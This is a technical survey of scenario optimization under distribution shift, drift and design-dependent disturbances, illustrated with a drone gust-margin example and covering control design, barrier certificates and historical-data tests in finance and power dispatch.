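This argument assumes that next winter's gusts follow the same distribution as last winter's, though it needs no model of the wind in any season. It fails for conditions that were never part of the mixture, such as a hidden regime that did not occur while the engineer was recording.

### Replacing each scenario with a ball

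Total variation is a poor measure of the change when all gusts become slightly stronger. If every recorded gust was exactly 30 centimetres and every future one will be 31, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, even though one extra centimetre of margin is enough. A more suitable measure accounts for how much the disturbances change.

The Wasserstein distance W between P and Q is the smallest average distance between a disturbance δ from P and a disturbance δ′ from Q, over all joint distributions of the two. Under the joint distribution that attains this minimum, δ and δ′ are more than r apart with probability at most W/r, by Markov's inequality.

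Now let the engineer replace each scenario with a ball of radius r, requiring the design to handle every disturbance within r of the scenario. Let V_r(x) be the probability under P that the ball around a new disturbance contains one that violates x. Suppose δ′ violates the design. Either δ′ lies within r of its partner δ, in which case the ball around δ contains a violation, or the two are more than r apart. Adding the probabilities gives

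V_Q(x) ≤ V_r(x) + W/r.

The program with balls is still an ordinary scenario program. Each ball depends only on its own scenario, so the balls are i.i.d. if the scenarios are. The designs that handle every scenario in a ball form a convex set, because that set is an intersection of convex sets. As long as a solution always exists, the 2008 theorem bounds V_r with the same d, and the engineer uses ε − W/r as the target for V_r.

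For the drone, the ball adds r to the largest gust. Suppose gusts are exponential and their mean rises from 10 to 11 centimetres. Multiplying every gust by 1.1 turns the old distribution into the new one and moves gusts by 1 centimetre on average, so W = 1 centimetre. Keeping W/r at 0.005 then requires r = 200 centimetres. Even with unlimited data, r must exceed 100 centimetres to keep W/r below 0.01.

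The radius has to be so large because W is an average, and a few large changes can produce the same average as many small ones. W would also be 1 if one gust in 200 became 200 centimetres stronger and the rest stayed the same, and the large radius is necessary to protect against that change. If the engineer knew that every gust grows by at most 1 centimetre, a radius of 1 centimetre would be enough and the correction term would vanish.

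The Prohorov distance distinguishes the two kinds of change. It is the smallest number ρ for which one can pair the original disturbances with the future ones so that all but a fraction ρ of them move by at most ρ. In *Ambiguous chance constrained problems and robust optimization*, Erdoğan and Iyengar (2006) used this distance to justify a program with a ball around each scenario. By the argument above, if the balls have radius ρ, the change in distribution adds at most ρ to the violation probability. Since ρ is both a distance and a probability, the result depends on whether the engineer measures gusts in centimetres or metres. Heinlein and colleagues add that the distance is hard to evaluate even for common distributions.

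It is more convenient to assume that all but a fraction p of disturbances move by at most r. Then V_Q ≤ V_r + p. For example, when every gust grows by 10%, only 0.5% of gusts grow by more than 5.3 centimetres, so with p = 0.005, r can be 5.3 centimetres instead of 200.

The table applies each correction to this example, with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵. Without correction, the engineer would use 1,146 gusts and an average margin of 76 centimetres, and could guarantee only that V_Q is at most 1.5%.

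| Assumption in place of Q = P | Bound on V_Q | Gusts needed | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gusts stay exponential and their mean rises by at most 10% | V^(10/11) | 1,819 | 81 cm |
| Chi-square distance at most 0.0101 | V + √(cV) | 3,022 | 86 cm |
| All but 0.5% of gusts grow by at most 5.3 cm | V_r + p | 2,297 | 88 cm |
| Wasserstein distance at most 1 cm | V_r + W/r | 2,297 | 283 cm |
| Total variation distance at most 0.035 | V + t | No number is enough | None |
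| No event more than M times as likely | M · V | No finite M exists | None |

The likelihood ratio did best for the 25 normal distributions but fails here because the new distribution has a slightly longer tail than the old one, so the ratio grows without limit for very strong gusts. The chi-square distance does well because the change is small. No measure is best for every kind of change, so the engineer has to know something about the change before choosing one.

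### Distributions that drift

So far all the scenarios have come from one distribution P. If the wind has been changing for years, the recorded gusts also come from different distributions. Shukla, Zhang and Xie (2024) treat this case in *Sample Complexity of Chance Constrained Optimization in Dynamic Environment*. Their scenarios are independent, but each comes from its own distribution, and the next disturbance comes from another. They assume that the Wasserstein distance between any two of these distributions is at most ρ, and put a ball of radius r around each scenario.

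Drift destroys the symmetry that the proof of the 2008 theorem needs. Shukla and colleagues therefore return to the method behind the weaker 2006 bound, which adds up the probabilities for all groups of d scenarios. Suppose the design computed from one such group violates the next disturbance with probability above ε. By the inequality for balls, each other scenario's ball then contains a violation with probability above ε − ρ/r. The design therefore satisfies all N − d of the others with probability at most (1 − ε + ρ/r)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. There are C(N, d) groups, so

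Pr{V_Q(x\*) > ε} ≤ C(N, d) (1 − ε + ρ/r)ᴺ⁻ᵈ.

The printed theorem has a different exponential on the right-hand side, which always exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. The formula above follows from the last steps of the proof, with an exponent of N − d instead of the printed N + 1 − d. For d = 1, ε = 0.01, ρ/r = 0.005 and β = 10⁻⁵, this formula requires 3,950 scenarios. If all the scenarios came from one P at distance ρ from Q, the 2008 theorem would require 2,297.

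Shukla and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the smallest interval that covers a random quantity. They use 309 scenarios, with ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁴ for a fixed distribution. Without an allowance for drift, the interval has a half-width of 3.25. With balls of radius 1.8, the half-width is 5.05 and β is 0.17. With balls of radius 2.4, the half-width is 5.65 and β is 0.0028. The interval is then 74% wider than without the allowance, and β is still 28 times the value set for a fixed distribution. They calculated these values of β and did not simulate a drift to count how often the interval failed, so the experiment shows how the bound behaves but does not test it.

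For non-convex problems the correction is simpler, because the original proof already adds up the probabilities for all groups. The violation level for a design with k essential scenarios increases by ρ/r. Shukla and colleagues plot the corrected levels for the controller with whole-number inputs, but again do not measure violations. If three scenarios determine that controller and ρ/r = 0.01, the bound rises from 3.9% to 4.9%, provided the controller can handle every disturbance in each ball.

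The distance can also depend on which two scenarios one compares, so that old scenarios can be further from the next disturbance than recent ones. For a single margin, this shows how slow the drift must be. Suppose the Wasserstein distance grows by *c* centimetres per flight. A gust recorded *a* flights ago then contributes a factor of 1 − (*ε* − *ca*/*r*) to the probability of a bad margin, as long as *ca*/*r* is less than *ε*. Older gusts contribute a factor of 1, so they don't strengthen the guarantee.

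Multiplying the factors gives a bound of about exp(−ε²r/(2c)), regardless of the record's length. To keep this bound at or below β = 10⁻⁵ with ε = 0.01 and a radius r of 20 centimetres, c must be at most 0.000087 centimetres per flight, or 1 centimetre in 11,500 flights. For exponential gusts with a mean of 10 centimetres, the mean can rise by at most 10% over those 11,500 flights. If the wind changes faster than that, the engineer needs a larger radius.

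### Choosing the size of the shift

Every number in these corrections (M, c, t, W or ρ) describes the future, and nobody can determine it from past records. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a related method that uses conformal prediction to plan a vehicle's path. They write that the size of the shift is unknowable without prior knowledge, and that one option is to treat it as a "tuning knob". They prefer to estimate it from a few trajectories recorded in the new conditions or, if there are none, in similar conditions.

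Rahaman and colleagues simulated a vehicle driving down a two-lane corridor past two moving obstacles, in ten environments that differed more and more from the one that supplied the original data. The predicted regions were meant to contain the obstacles' true paths at least 90% of the time. With only the original data and a plan fixed at the start, the vehicle often broke the safety requirement. Violations still occurred when a generative model produced synthetic data for the current conditions. When the researchers also enlarged the regions to allow for an estimated shift, the regions met the 90% target in all ten environments, with almost no safety violations.

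The ten environments differ only in how far to the side the obstacles head, which the vehicle can measure from their sideways speed. The model was trained on every second environment, so the result supports interpolating between known conditions but is not evidence about unanticipated kinds of change. The vehicle also collided less often when it replanned at every step, even where the predictions missed their target. A controller with feedback can therefore be safer than its scenario guarantee suggests.

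### Disturbances that react to the design

Sometimes the design itself causes the shift. Suppose the tower shelters the air around it, so that a drone flying with a larger margin meets stronger gusts. The gust distribution P_x then depends on the margin x. If the engineer changes the margin, gusts recorded with the old one come from the wrong distribution, even if the weather stays the same.

*Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) defines a solution for such problems as a fixed point. A design x\* is a performative solution if it has the lowest objective value among designs that meet the chance constraint under P_x\*, the distribution that x\* itself produces. Zhu and Han show that such a solution is equivalent to an equilibrium of a game in which the designer and the environment each play a best response to the other.

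Suppose the drone's gusts are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 + 0.1x centimetres, where x is the margin. An exponential gust exceeds 4.605 times its mean with probability 1%, so the fixed point satisfies x = 4.605(10 + 0.1x), which gives 85 centimetres. If the mean rose by more than 0.217 centimetres per centimetre of margin, there would be no solution, because each increase in the margin would raise the gust size exceeded with probability 1% by more than that increase.

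Zhu and Han give a proof that a solution exists if, among other conditions, P_x changes continuously with x and some design in a bounded set always meets the constraint. Their proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which also requires the set of best designs to be convex. They do not show that it is, and designs that satisfy a chance constraint need not form a convex set. The set of best designs is convex if it always contains exactly one design, which they assume later.

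To find the solution without a model of P_x, they alternate between sampling and design:

1. Put the current design x_t into use and draw N_t independent disturbances from the distribution it produces.
2. Solve the scenario program for those disturbances to obtain x_(t+1), then repeat with the new design.

In each round, the 2008 theorem bounds the new design's probability of failure only under the distribution that produced the scenarios, which is the distribution of disturbances under the old design. Suppose the drone starts with a margin of 50 centimetres, which gives a mean gust of 15 centimetres. Under that distribution, a new margin of 69 centimetres has a violation probability of 1%. But using the new margin raises the mean gust to 16.9 centimetres, and the drone then fails on 1.7% of flights.

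A correction similar to the total variation one fixes this. Zhu and Han assume that changing the design by a distance s changes any given design's probability of failure by at most L · s, for some constant L. The new design's violation probability under its own distribution is then at most ε + L · s, where s is the size of the last step. In the drone example, L is at most 0.0037 per centimetre, so a last step of 1 centimetre adds at most 0.37 percentage points. The correction shrinks to zero as the designs converge. But the engineer must know L, which requires some knowledge of how the environment reacts.

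Zhu and Han prove that the designs converge if each round solves the chance-constrained problem exactly and shrinks the distance between any two designs by a fixed factor. For the drone this factor is 0.46. They extend the result to scenario solutions, with sample sizes that grow slowly from round to round, by assuming that the scenario solution approaches the exact one as N grows.

The gust margin violates that assumption. With a mean of 10 centimetres, the exact margin for ε = 0.01 is 46 centimetres, but the largest of 1,146 gusts averages 76 centimetres and the largest of a million averages 144. The solution to a scenario program must satisfy every scenario, so with more data it approaches the robust design, not the one that permits a 1% probability of violation.

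The feedback then multiplies the excess. With 1,146 gusts in each round, the drone's margin settles at an average of 320 centimetres, nearly four times the fixed point. With more than 12,366 gusts per round, the average margin grows without limit. The engineer could avoid this by discarding a fraction close to ε of the scenarios, so that the margin approaches the exact margin as N grows.

Zhu and Han tested their method on a filter that blocks malicious prompts to a language model. The filter is a linear classifier that takes embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the text of each prompt. Simulated attackers reword their prompts in response to the filter, and over successive rounds the classifier and the prompts moved towards a stable configuration. Zhu and Han do not report how often the final filter failed, so the experiment illustrates convergence but not the violation guarantee.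 The printed formula for the attackers' response also has the wrong sign, so it moves malicious prompts further onto the blocked side of the classifier and makes the requirement easier to meet instead of harder.

If a design changes the disturbances it faces, an engineer can still get a guarantee by fixing the design and then testing it. When the drone flies with a margin of x centimetres on 1,146 new and independent flights, the gusts come from P_x itself, so the bound for a test without failures applies without any knowledge of L. This assumes that the environment reacts to a given design in the same way each time and has finished reacting before the test begins. Sheltered air around a tower probably meets that condition, but attackers who keep looking for new wordings do not.

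## Control and verification studies with simulated scenarios

In the gust problem, a scenario is a gust, the design is a single margin, and a violation is a gust that exceeds it. In other control problems the engineer has more choice, and a scenario can be a plant (the system under control), a sequence of disturbances or a single simulation step. The guarantee covers only what the engineer defines as a violation, which may be much narrower than a failure of the controller.

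### Robust controller design

In robust controller design, the use that Calafiore and Campi developed in 2006, one scenario is usually one possible plant. The example with 5,206 sampled plants from Campi and colleagues shows the ingredients. The plant's output follows

y_(t+1) = a·y_t + b·u_t + c₁·w_t + c₂·w_(t−1),

where w is measurable noise with variance 1 and u is the input. A compensator, u_t = k₁w_t + k₂w_(t−1), tries to cancel the noise. The four plant coefficients depend on the two uncertain parameters. The program chooses k₁, k₂ and a number h, and it minimises h subject to the output variance being at most h for every sampled plant. A violation is a plant whose output variance exceeds h.

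The solution has h = 1.16. With d = 3, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the variance therefore exceeds 1.16 on at most 1% of the square of parameters. Averaged over samples, this share is at most 3/5,207, or about 0.06%. Campi and colleagues plot the variance over the whole square but report no violation rate. According to their formulas, a compensator tuned to the nominal plant cancels the noise there completely but leaves a variance of 4.8 at one corner of the square. The scenario design performs worse at the nominal plant, with a variance of 0.12, but reduces the variance at that corner to 1.0.

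Choi, Deo and colleagues did measure violations in *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024). Their plant has four uncertain, normally distributed coefficients, and their controller has two gains. The roots of a cubic polynomial determine whether the controlled system is stable, and the program requires three of the polynomial's coefficients to lie between 1 and 3. With β = 0.05, the explicit sample-size formula requires about 10,000 plants for ε = 0.001 and about a million for ε = 10⁻⁵. For ε = 10⁻⁵, the solver found no feasible solution within an hour. Choi and colleagues attribute this to numerical difficulties, though a large enough sample from a normal distribution would also leave no controller that satisfies every constraint.

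They then scaled the constraints, tightening them by a factor of 1.2, which reduced the sample to about 30,000 plants and the computing time to about 65 seconds. In 100 repetitions, each tested on 10⁹ new plants, the scaled designs violated the requirement less often than ε allowed but used more control effort. The theorem behind the scaling covers only the limit as ε goes to zero, so the experiment adds evidence about practical values of ε, for this plant and this distribution.

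In this study, a violation means that a coefficient falls outside its interval, not that the system is unstable. The polynomial z³ + z² + z + 3 meets the requirement, but a system with that polynomial is unstable. Designers often use such substitute requirements because the real goal would make the program non-convex. The post-design method of Carè and colleagues is useful here because it can bound the probability of instability using the same sample.

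### Predictive control

A predictive controller plans its inputs for the next few steps, applies only the first, measures the new state and plans again. Each scenario is a sequence of disturbances over the planning horizon, and the decision variables are the planned inputs. The engineer can define a violation as the next state leaving the permitted region, or as any state in the plan leaving it.

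*The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues, 2013) focuses on the next state. The example system has two state variables, two inputs and a horizon of five steps, so a plan has ten numbers. Both state variables should stay at or above 1, but the controller may violate this requirement in up to 10% of steps. Earlier methods needed about 400 scenarios at each step and violated the requirement in only about 0.05% of steps, which made the controller far more cautious than the 10% limit requires.

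Schildbach and colleagues needed only 19 scenarios. Among the inputs, only the first affects the next state, and it consists of two numbers, so at most two scenarios can be support constraints for the requirement on the next state. By the ranking argument for the next disturbance, the average violation probability is at most 2/(19 + 1), or 10%. In a simulation of 10,000 steps, the state left the permitted region in 9.87% of steps. Discarding scenarios changed the average cost little but reduced its fluctuations. With 1,295 scenarios and 100 removed at each step, the average cost fell from 3.78 to 3.72, its standard deviation fell from 0.54 to 0.42, and the violation rate was 8.06%.

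This guarantee has no β because it bounds an average. With 19 scenarios and d = 2, the 2008 theorem allows the violation probability of a given plan to exceed 10% in up to 42% of samples. Such odds would be unacceptable for the drone's margin, because the engineer draws only one sample and keeps the margin it gives. The predictive controller draws a new sample at every step, so high and low violation probabilities average out within a single run.

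The states are strongly dependent because each one follows from the last, but Schildbach and colleagues prove that the long-run share of violations is at most 10% with probability one. The new disturbance and scenarios at each step are independent of the past, so the differences between the actual violations and their conditional probabilities have mean zero given the past, and their average tends to zero. The proof assumes that the program has a solution at every step and that the real disturbances follow the distribution of the sampled ones.

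*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* bounds the probability that any of the next 20 predicted outputs leaves its limits. The controller flies a simulated Boeing 747 and predicts its motion by combining 961 recorded stretches of input and output, so d = 961. Each scenario is a sequence of 20 prediction errors drawn from a buffer of 400 of the controller's earlier errors. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶, the explicit formula requires 19,497 scenarios, and the exact sum requires about 11,100.

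The simulations used 50 scenarios, fewer than the number of variables, so the 2008 bound equals 1 and gives no guarantee. The controller still had no violations in 200 steps near the limits, compared with 82 for the same controller without scenarios. On a nonlinear system of two water tanks, with 20 scenarios instead of the required 3,797, violations fell from 397 to 40.

The aircraft result is encouraging but is weak evidence that the probability of a violation is small. Even if the 200 steps were independent, a run without violations would show only that the probability of a violation per step is at most 6.7%, at β = 10⁻⁶. The simulation and the theorem also concern different events, since the simulation checks actual outputs one step at a time and the theorem bounds the probability that a whole plan fails.

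### Single steps and whole trajectories

In *Robust Model Predictive Control via Scenario Optimization*, Calafiore and Fagiano (2012) guarantee that a predictive controller meets its constraints at each step with a chosen probability. If that probability is 99%, a violation may still be likely over a whole flight. With independent disturbances and a 1% violation probability at each of 100 steps, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

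Without independence, the union bound on the probability of at least one violation in a 100-step flight is 100 × 1% = 100%, and the probability can be that high. If every flight has exactly one violation, at a step chosen at random, each step has a violation probability of 1% and no flight is free of violations. At the other extreme, if one flight in 100 fails at every step and the others never fail, the probability of at least one violation is 1%. A bound for single steps can't distinguish these cases, because each step has a violation probability of 1% in both.

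The confidence parameter accumulates in the same way. A controller that solves a new scenario program at each of 100 steps has a probability of up to 100β of drawing an unrepresentative sample at least once. This is negligible when β is 10⁻¹⁰ but not when β is 0.01.

An engineer who wants to limit violations to 1% of flights could lower ε for each step to 0.0001 and apply the union bound. For the drone's single margin with β = 10⁻⁵, this takes 115,124 gusts. Alternatively, the engineer could treat each whole flight as one scenario and count it as a violation if any step fails. This takes 1,146 simulated flights of 100 gusts each, or 114,600 gusts in all. The amount of simulation is almost the same, but sampling whole flights requires no assumption about how gusts within a flight depend on one another. It also avoids the union bound, which is loose when violations cluster.

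The program stays convex if each step's requirement is convex, because a design must satisfy all 100 requirements to handle the whole flight. Feedback can destroy this convexity, since the state at step 50 depends nonlinearly on the controller's gains. In their example with 300-step disturbances, Campi and colleagues avoid this problem by writing the controller in terms of a filter Q, applied to the part of the output that the known plant model does not explain. Both the input and the output are then linear functions of Q's coefficients. A violation occurs if the input exceeds the actuator's limit at any step or the total squared output exceeds the optimised bound.

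A guarantee for 300 steps does not extend to step 301. It also covers only the starting conditions in the sample, so if flights begin in different states, the engineer must draw the initial state as part of each scenario.

### Barrier certificates

Some requirements have no time limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) defines a vehicle as safe in a set of traffic states if it never leaves that set under any permitted disturbance. No finite simulation can check this directly, but a barrier certificate reduces the question to single steps.

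A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state, one of whose level sets separates the states that the system can reach from the unsafe ones. In its usual form it has three properties, for some level η:

- B is at most η at every initial state.
- B is greater than η at every unsafe state.
- B never increases from one step to the next.

A trajectory that starts at or below η then never rises above it, so it never becomes unsafe. As *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* points out, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing to find a certificate does not show that the system is unsafe.

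If the dynamics are unknown, the engineer can draw states at random and simulate one step from each. Each scenario is then a pair, a state x and its successor x⁺. Suppose the system has two state variables and B is a quadratic polynomial, which has six coefficients. The program minimises a number t over t and these coefficients, subject to B(x⁺) − B(x) ≤ t for every sampled pair. The constraints are linear in the seven unknowns, so the program is convex. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, it needs about 2,430 pairs. If the minimum t is zero or negative, B does not increase in the step from any sampled state.

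The theorem then bounds the share of states from which B might increase, weighted by the sampling distribution, but not the share of unsafe trajectories, which can be far larger. Suppose the drone's drift x from its station lies between 0 and 100 centimetres, flights start at a drift of 20 or less, and a drift of 80 means a collision. The drift normally shrinks by 1% per step, but a narrow jet of air between 10 and 10.2 centimetres pushes the drone to 90. The engineer proposes B(x) = x, with η = 50, and tests it on 1,146 states drawn uniformly from the whole range.

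Only 0.2% of states lie in the jet, well within the 1% that the certificate permits, and there is a 10% chance that all 1,146 sampled states miss it. But a drone that starts between 10 and 20 centimetres drifts inwards in steps of at most 0.2 centimetres, which are too small to jump over the jet. If starting positions are uniform between 0 and 20 centimetres, half of all flights end in a collision. If the engineer had simulated 1,146 whole flights instead, about 573 would have failed.

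### From sampled states to every state

The jet causes trouble because the system behaves quite differently at two almost identical states. A Lipschitz bound rules this out by limiting the change in a function's value to at most L · s when its input moves a distance s. When the engineer knows the constant L, each sampled state also provides information about nearby states.

The certificate must hold with some room to spare for this to work. "B never increases" leaves no room at a state where the system rests, because B doesn't change there. The engineer can instead require

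g(x) = B(x⁺) − 0.9·B(x) − 0.1·η ≤ 0.

If B(x) ≤ η, then B(x⁺) ≤ η, and the second inequality is strict at a resting state where B(x) < η. The program now minimises t subject to g ≤ t at every sampled state.

Each of the n state variables is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and states are drawn uniformly from the resulting cube. The distance between two states is the largest difference in any variable. The states within r of any state fill at least a share rⁿ of the cube, with the smallest share at a corner. If g exceeds t on no more than a share rⁿ of the cube, every state is within r of one where g is at most t. Then g is at most t + Lr everywhere, so the certificate is valid for every state if t ≤ −Lr.

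The violation level must therefore be ε = rⁿ, which shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables. The table gives the number of scenarios needed for r = 0.1, β = 10⁻⁵ and a quadratic B. Its last column gives the number of points in a regular grid that has a point within 0.1 of every state.

| State variables n | Required ε | Unknowns d | Random states needed | Grid points needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
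| 2 | 0.01 | 7 | 2,430 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 16 | 390,000 | 625 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 29 | 58 million | 15,625 |

The grid is the better choice when an engineer can start the simulator in any state, because it needs far fewer points and gives a result without ε or β. Random states make sense when the engineer cannot choose where a trajectory starts. Both methods need many more starting states in high dimensions. A smaller margin in the certificate or a larger L requires a smaller r. With six state variables, halving r multiplies the number of grid points by 64 and the number of random states by about as much.

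The calculation also assumes that one simulated step reveals g exactly. If the system is noisy, another step from the same state may end elsewhere. Weng and colleagues note that, for this reason, visiting a state once in a driving test is not necessarily enough.

The Lipschitz constant L is usually the most doubtful part of the argument. The drone with the jet has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the argument correctly fails to certify it. But an engineer who estimates L from sampled states that all missed the jet will get a small value and see no sign of a problem. Knowing L requires information about how the system behaves between the samples, which the samples alone can't provide.

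### One trajectory instead of millions

The control theorist Abolfazl Lavaei and several co-authors object to the number of trajectories that i.i.d. sampling requires. Gardner, Nejati and colleagues (2025) write in *TRUST* that an engineer can take only one input-output pair from each trajectory, so reaching the desired confidence may require up to millions of trajectories. The 58 million random states in the table would require 58 million restarts, which may be feasible in a simulator but not with a real aircraft.

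Their alternative needs only one trajectory, together with knowledge of the form of the system's equations. A small example shows how it works. Suppose the engineer knows that a system has the form x⁺ = ax + bu but doesn't know a or b. Two recorded steps are enough:

- From x = 1, with input 0, the system moved to 1.2.
- From x = 1.2, with input 1, it moved to 2.44.

If the values in the first step are multiplied by 1.84 and those in the second by −0.7, the states add up to 1, the inputs to −0.7 and the next states to 0.5. Because the system is linear, an input of −0.7 at x = 1 must lead to 0.5. The controller u = −0.7x therefore halves the state at every step, from any starting point. The engineer has designed it without computing a or b, although both could be calculated from these two steps.

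The software tool *TRUST* applies the same idea to linear systems and to systems with polynomial dynamics. For a polynomial system, the user lists the monomials that may appear in the equations, such as x₁² or x₁x₂. The tool arranges the recorded data in a matrix with one row for each monomial and one column for each time. This matrix must have full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. This requires at least as many recorded times as monomials, and Gardner and colleagues ask for more. The tool checks the rank and then searches for a barrier certificate and a controller together. If it succeeds, the guarantee covers every trajectory from the initial set for unlimited time, without ε or β.

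The rank condition shows that the data are varied enough, but not that the list of monomials is right. Suppose the system in the example also has a term 0.1x³ that the engineer doesn't know about. The same inputs now produce the steps from 1 to 1.3 and from 1.3 to about 2.78. The rank condition still holds, and the same calculation gives u = −0.734x, which should again halve the state at each step. But with this controller, any state above 2.3 actually grows without limit. More data could reveal the error, but only if the engineer checks for it.

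*TRUST* also assumes that no noise acts on the system. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (Lavaei, 2025) extends the method to noise with an unknown distribution by averaging over several repetitions of an experiment. The certificate B must now be non-negative, at most η at the initial states and at least a larger number, D, at the unsafe ones. Its expected value one step after a state x must be at most κB(x) + ψ, where κ is below 1. The probability that a trajectory reaches an unsafe state within T steps is then at most (η + ψT)/D.

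This version requires upper bounds on the mean and covariance of the noise, and a list of functions rich enough to contain the true dynamics. It also assumes that the noise driving the system is i.i.d. across time steps, although the recorded states may depend on one another. Steady wind like that in the 20-day record would violate this assumption too.

The scenario approach needs no list of monomials and works with a simulator that the engineer can run but not inspect. Lavaei acknowledges that it can ensure safety for general Lipschitz nonlinear systems, while single-trajectory methods are mainly limited to classes such as polynomial systems.

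The figure of millions also depends on the claim, since a statement about every state forces ε down to rⁿ. The engineer can claim that at most 1% of flights exceed a single margin from 1,146 independent flights, each of which contributes all its data rather than one pair. If only one long trajectory exists, the engineer can keep widely spaced readings from it, as with the wind sensor, but must know how fast the dependence between readings fades. Single-trajectory methods are preferable when physics fixes the form of the equations and experiments are expensive, and scenarios are preferable when that form is unknown and restarts are cheap.

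### What a simulation can test

Once a controller is fixed, a simulator can measure its violation probability V almost directly. Calafiore and Campi recommended doing this in 2005, using Hoeffding's inequality. The failure rate observed in M fresh scenarios differs from V by more than s with probability at most 2·exp(−2s²M). Measuring V to within 0.1 percentage points, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of a larger error, takes about 7.3 million scenarios.

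Such measurements are useful for exposing conservatism. Earlier predictive controllers had a violation rate of 0.05% when the user had allowed 10%, which showed that those methods required far too many scenarios. Repeating the whole design with new samples also tests the predicted distribution of V and can reveal a mistake in a proof or program.

A small β is much harder to test. Observing an event with probability 10⁻¹⁰ would take billions of repetitions, so the engineer relies on the proof for such values. Even moderate values can be hard to test. Choi and colleagues set β = 0.05, which would allow about five bad designs in 100 repetitions, but they used the cautious explicit formula. With two gains and ε = 0.001, the exact sum for the unscaled program is 0.05%, so 100 repetitions would very probably produce no bad designs.

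Repeating a simulation, however many times, does not test the i.i.d. assumption, because the simulator's random number generator supplies it. An engineer can violate the assumption on purpose, as in the simulations with a mismatched distribution, and measure the effect. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* includes such an experiment, in which the controller keeps updating its buffer of errors while the noise changes. When the sensor noise doubled, violations became more frequent until the buffer reflected the new noise level. The controller had 11 violations over the whole run, compared with 97 for the version without scenarios. The theorem does not cover this run, because the errors no longer follow one distribution.

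That experiment measures the effect of one change that the researchers chose. To find out whether the noise on a real aircraft changes in that way, and how quickly, an engineer needs records from the aircraft. There are usually too few of these to measure a small V directly. A scenario bound is most useful in this situation, but simulation is also least able to check the bound's assumptions here.

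## How far recorded data can test the assumption

An engineer with a record of real disturbances can compute a design from the older part and count how often the design violates its constraints under the disturbances in the newer part. How much the engineer can learn from the count depends on how they divide the record and how it was produced.

### Scenario bounds on historical data

Financial returns are a natural source of recorded scenarios. In the lecture slides *The Scenario Approach to Stochastic Optimization*, Campi introduces the method with a portfolio problem in which each scenario consists of the returns of all the assets over one past period. In *Direct Data-Driven Portfolio Optimization with Guaranteed Shortfall Probability*, Calafiore (2013) tested a scheme of this kind on the daily prices of three bond indexes, a German stock index, the yen and a commodity index from 1 September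 2006 to 6 April 2012.

The program used N consecutive days as scenarios. It chose a portfolio and the highest return level γ that the portfolio would have reached on all but q of those days. A return below γ on the next day counted as a violation, called a shortfall. The window then moved forward by one day, so each test day came after the days used to choose the portfolio. The theorem bounds the average shortfall probability if daily returns are i.i.d.

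The table compares the guaranteed levels with the observed rates. The third column gives the largest share of days that Calafiore's formula allows the program to discard, recomputed here for six assets.

| Promised level | Window N | Share of days discarded | Observed shortfall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 400 | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 400 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 400 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 25% | 1,000 | 13.6% | 13.1% |
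| 10% | 1,000 | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The observed shortfall rate was below the scenario bound every time. A method that assumed normally distributed returns did worse at the 5% level, with shortfalls on 7.3% of days for N = 400. But the scenario bound is so loose here that the observed rate could stay below it even if the market changed considerably. Comparing the shortfall rate on new days with the share of discarded days is a more sensitive test. If returns are i.i.d., the rate should be about equal to that share or somewhat higher, because the program fitted the portfolio to the old days.

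With 400-day windows, the rates fit this expectation. With 1,000-day windows, large losses at the 5% and 10% levels were much rarer in the tests than in the design data. This is probably because those tests could start only in about autumn 2010, when the market had become more favourable to the investor, while every window still contained the crash of autumn 2008. The evidence is thin, though, since a rate of 0.3% over roughly 400 test days means a single day of large loss.

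Calafiore also plotted the correlations between returns on different days. Most were within two standard errors of zero, and he concluded that they did not necessarily rule out the i.i.d. assumption as a working hypothesis. But uncorrelated returns can still be strongly dependent. Suppose the size of the daily return is drawn independently every 20 days and stays fixed in between, while a fair coin decides each day whether it is a gain or a loss. The correlation between any two days is then zero, but a window of 400 days contains only 20 independent sizes.

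*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) uses electricity demand in mainland Spain on 2,870 weekdays from 2014 to 2024. Each scenario is one day's hourly demand, and the design is a schedule for four generators that must cover demand in all 24 hours. The schedule has 480 variables, 384 of them binary, so the problem is not convex. But demand only sets a minimum for total output in each hour, so at most 24 scenarios, those with the highest demand in each hour, determine which schedules are acceptable. Gallo and colleagues prove that the 2008 bound therefore holds with d = 24, even for a schedule that is not optimal.

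They solved the problem 12 times, once for each calendar month together with its two neighbours, to make the days more nearly identically distributed. Half of the days in each three-month group, about 360, served as scenarios. For β = 10⁻⁶, the 2008 sum bounds the violation probability by about 15%. In all 12 cases, the violation rate on the other half of the days was below this bound and below the tighter bounds based on complexity.

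The design and test days came from the same calendar months. Unless the halves also separated early years from late ones, the result gives little evidence of how a schedule based on old data would perform in a later year. Neighbouring days can also fall into different halves, so days from the same heat wave can appear in both the scenarios and the test.

Historical tests like these are uncommon in power systems. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part II)*, reviewed the applications and found that almost all studies of generator dispatch, a central problem, checked their solutions by Monte Carlo simulation. In their own comparison, they used 2,048 simulated load errors for a 24-node network and tested each solution on 10,000 more from the same distribution. The errors at different nodes were independent, although a heat wave would raise demand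 at many nodes at once. Geng and Xie call for comparisons on realistic data.

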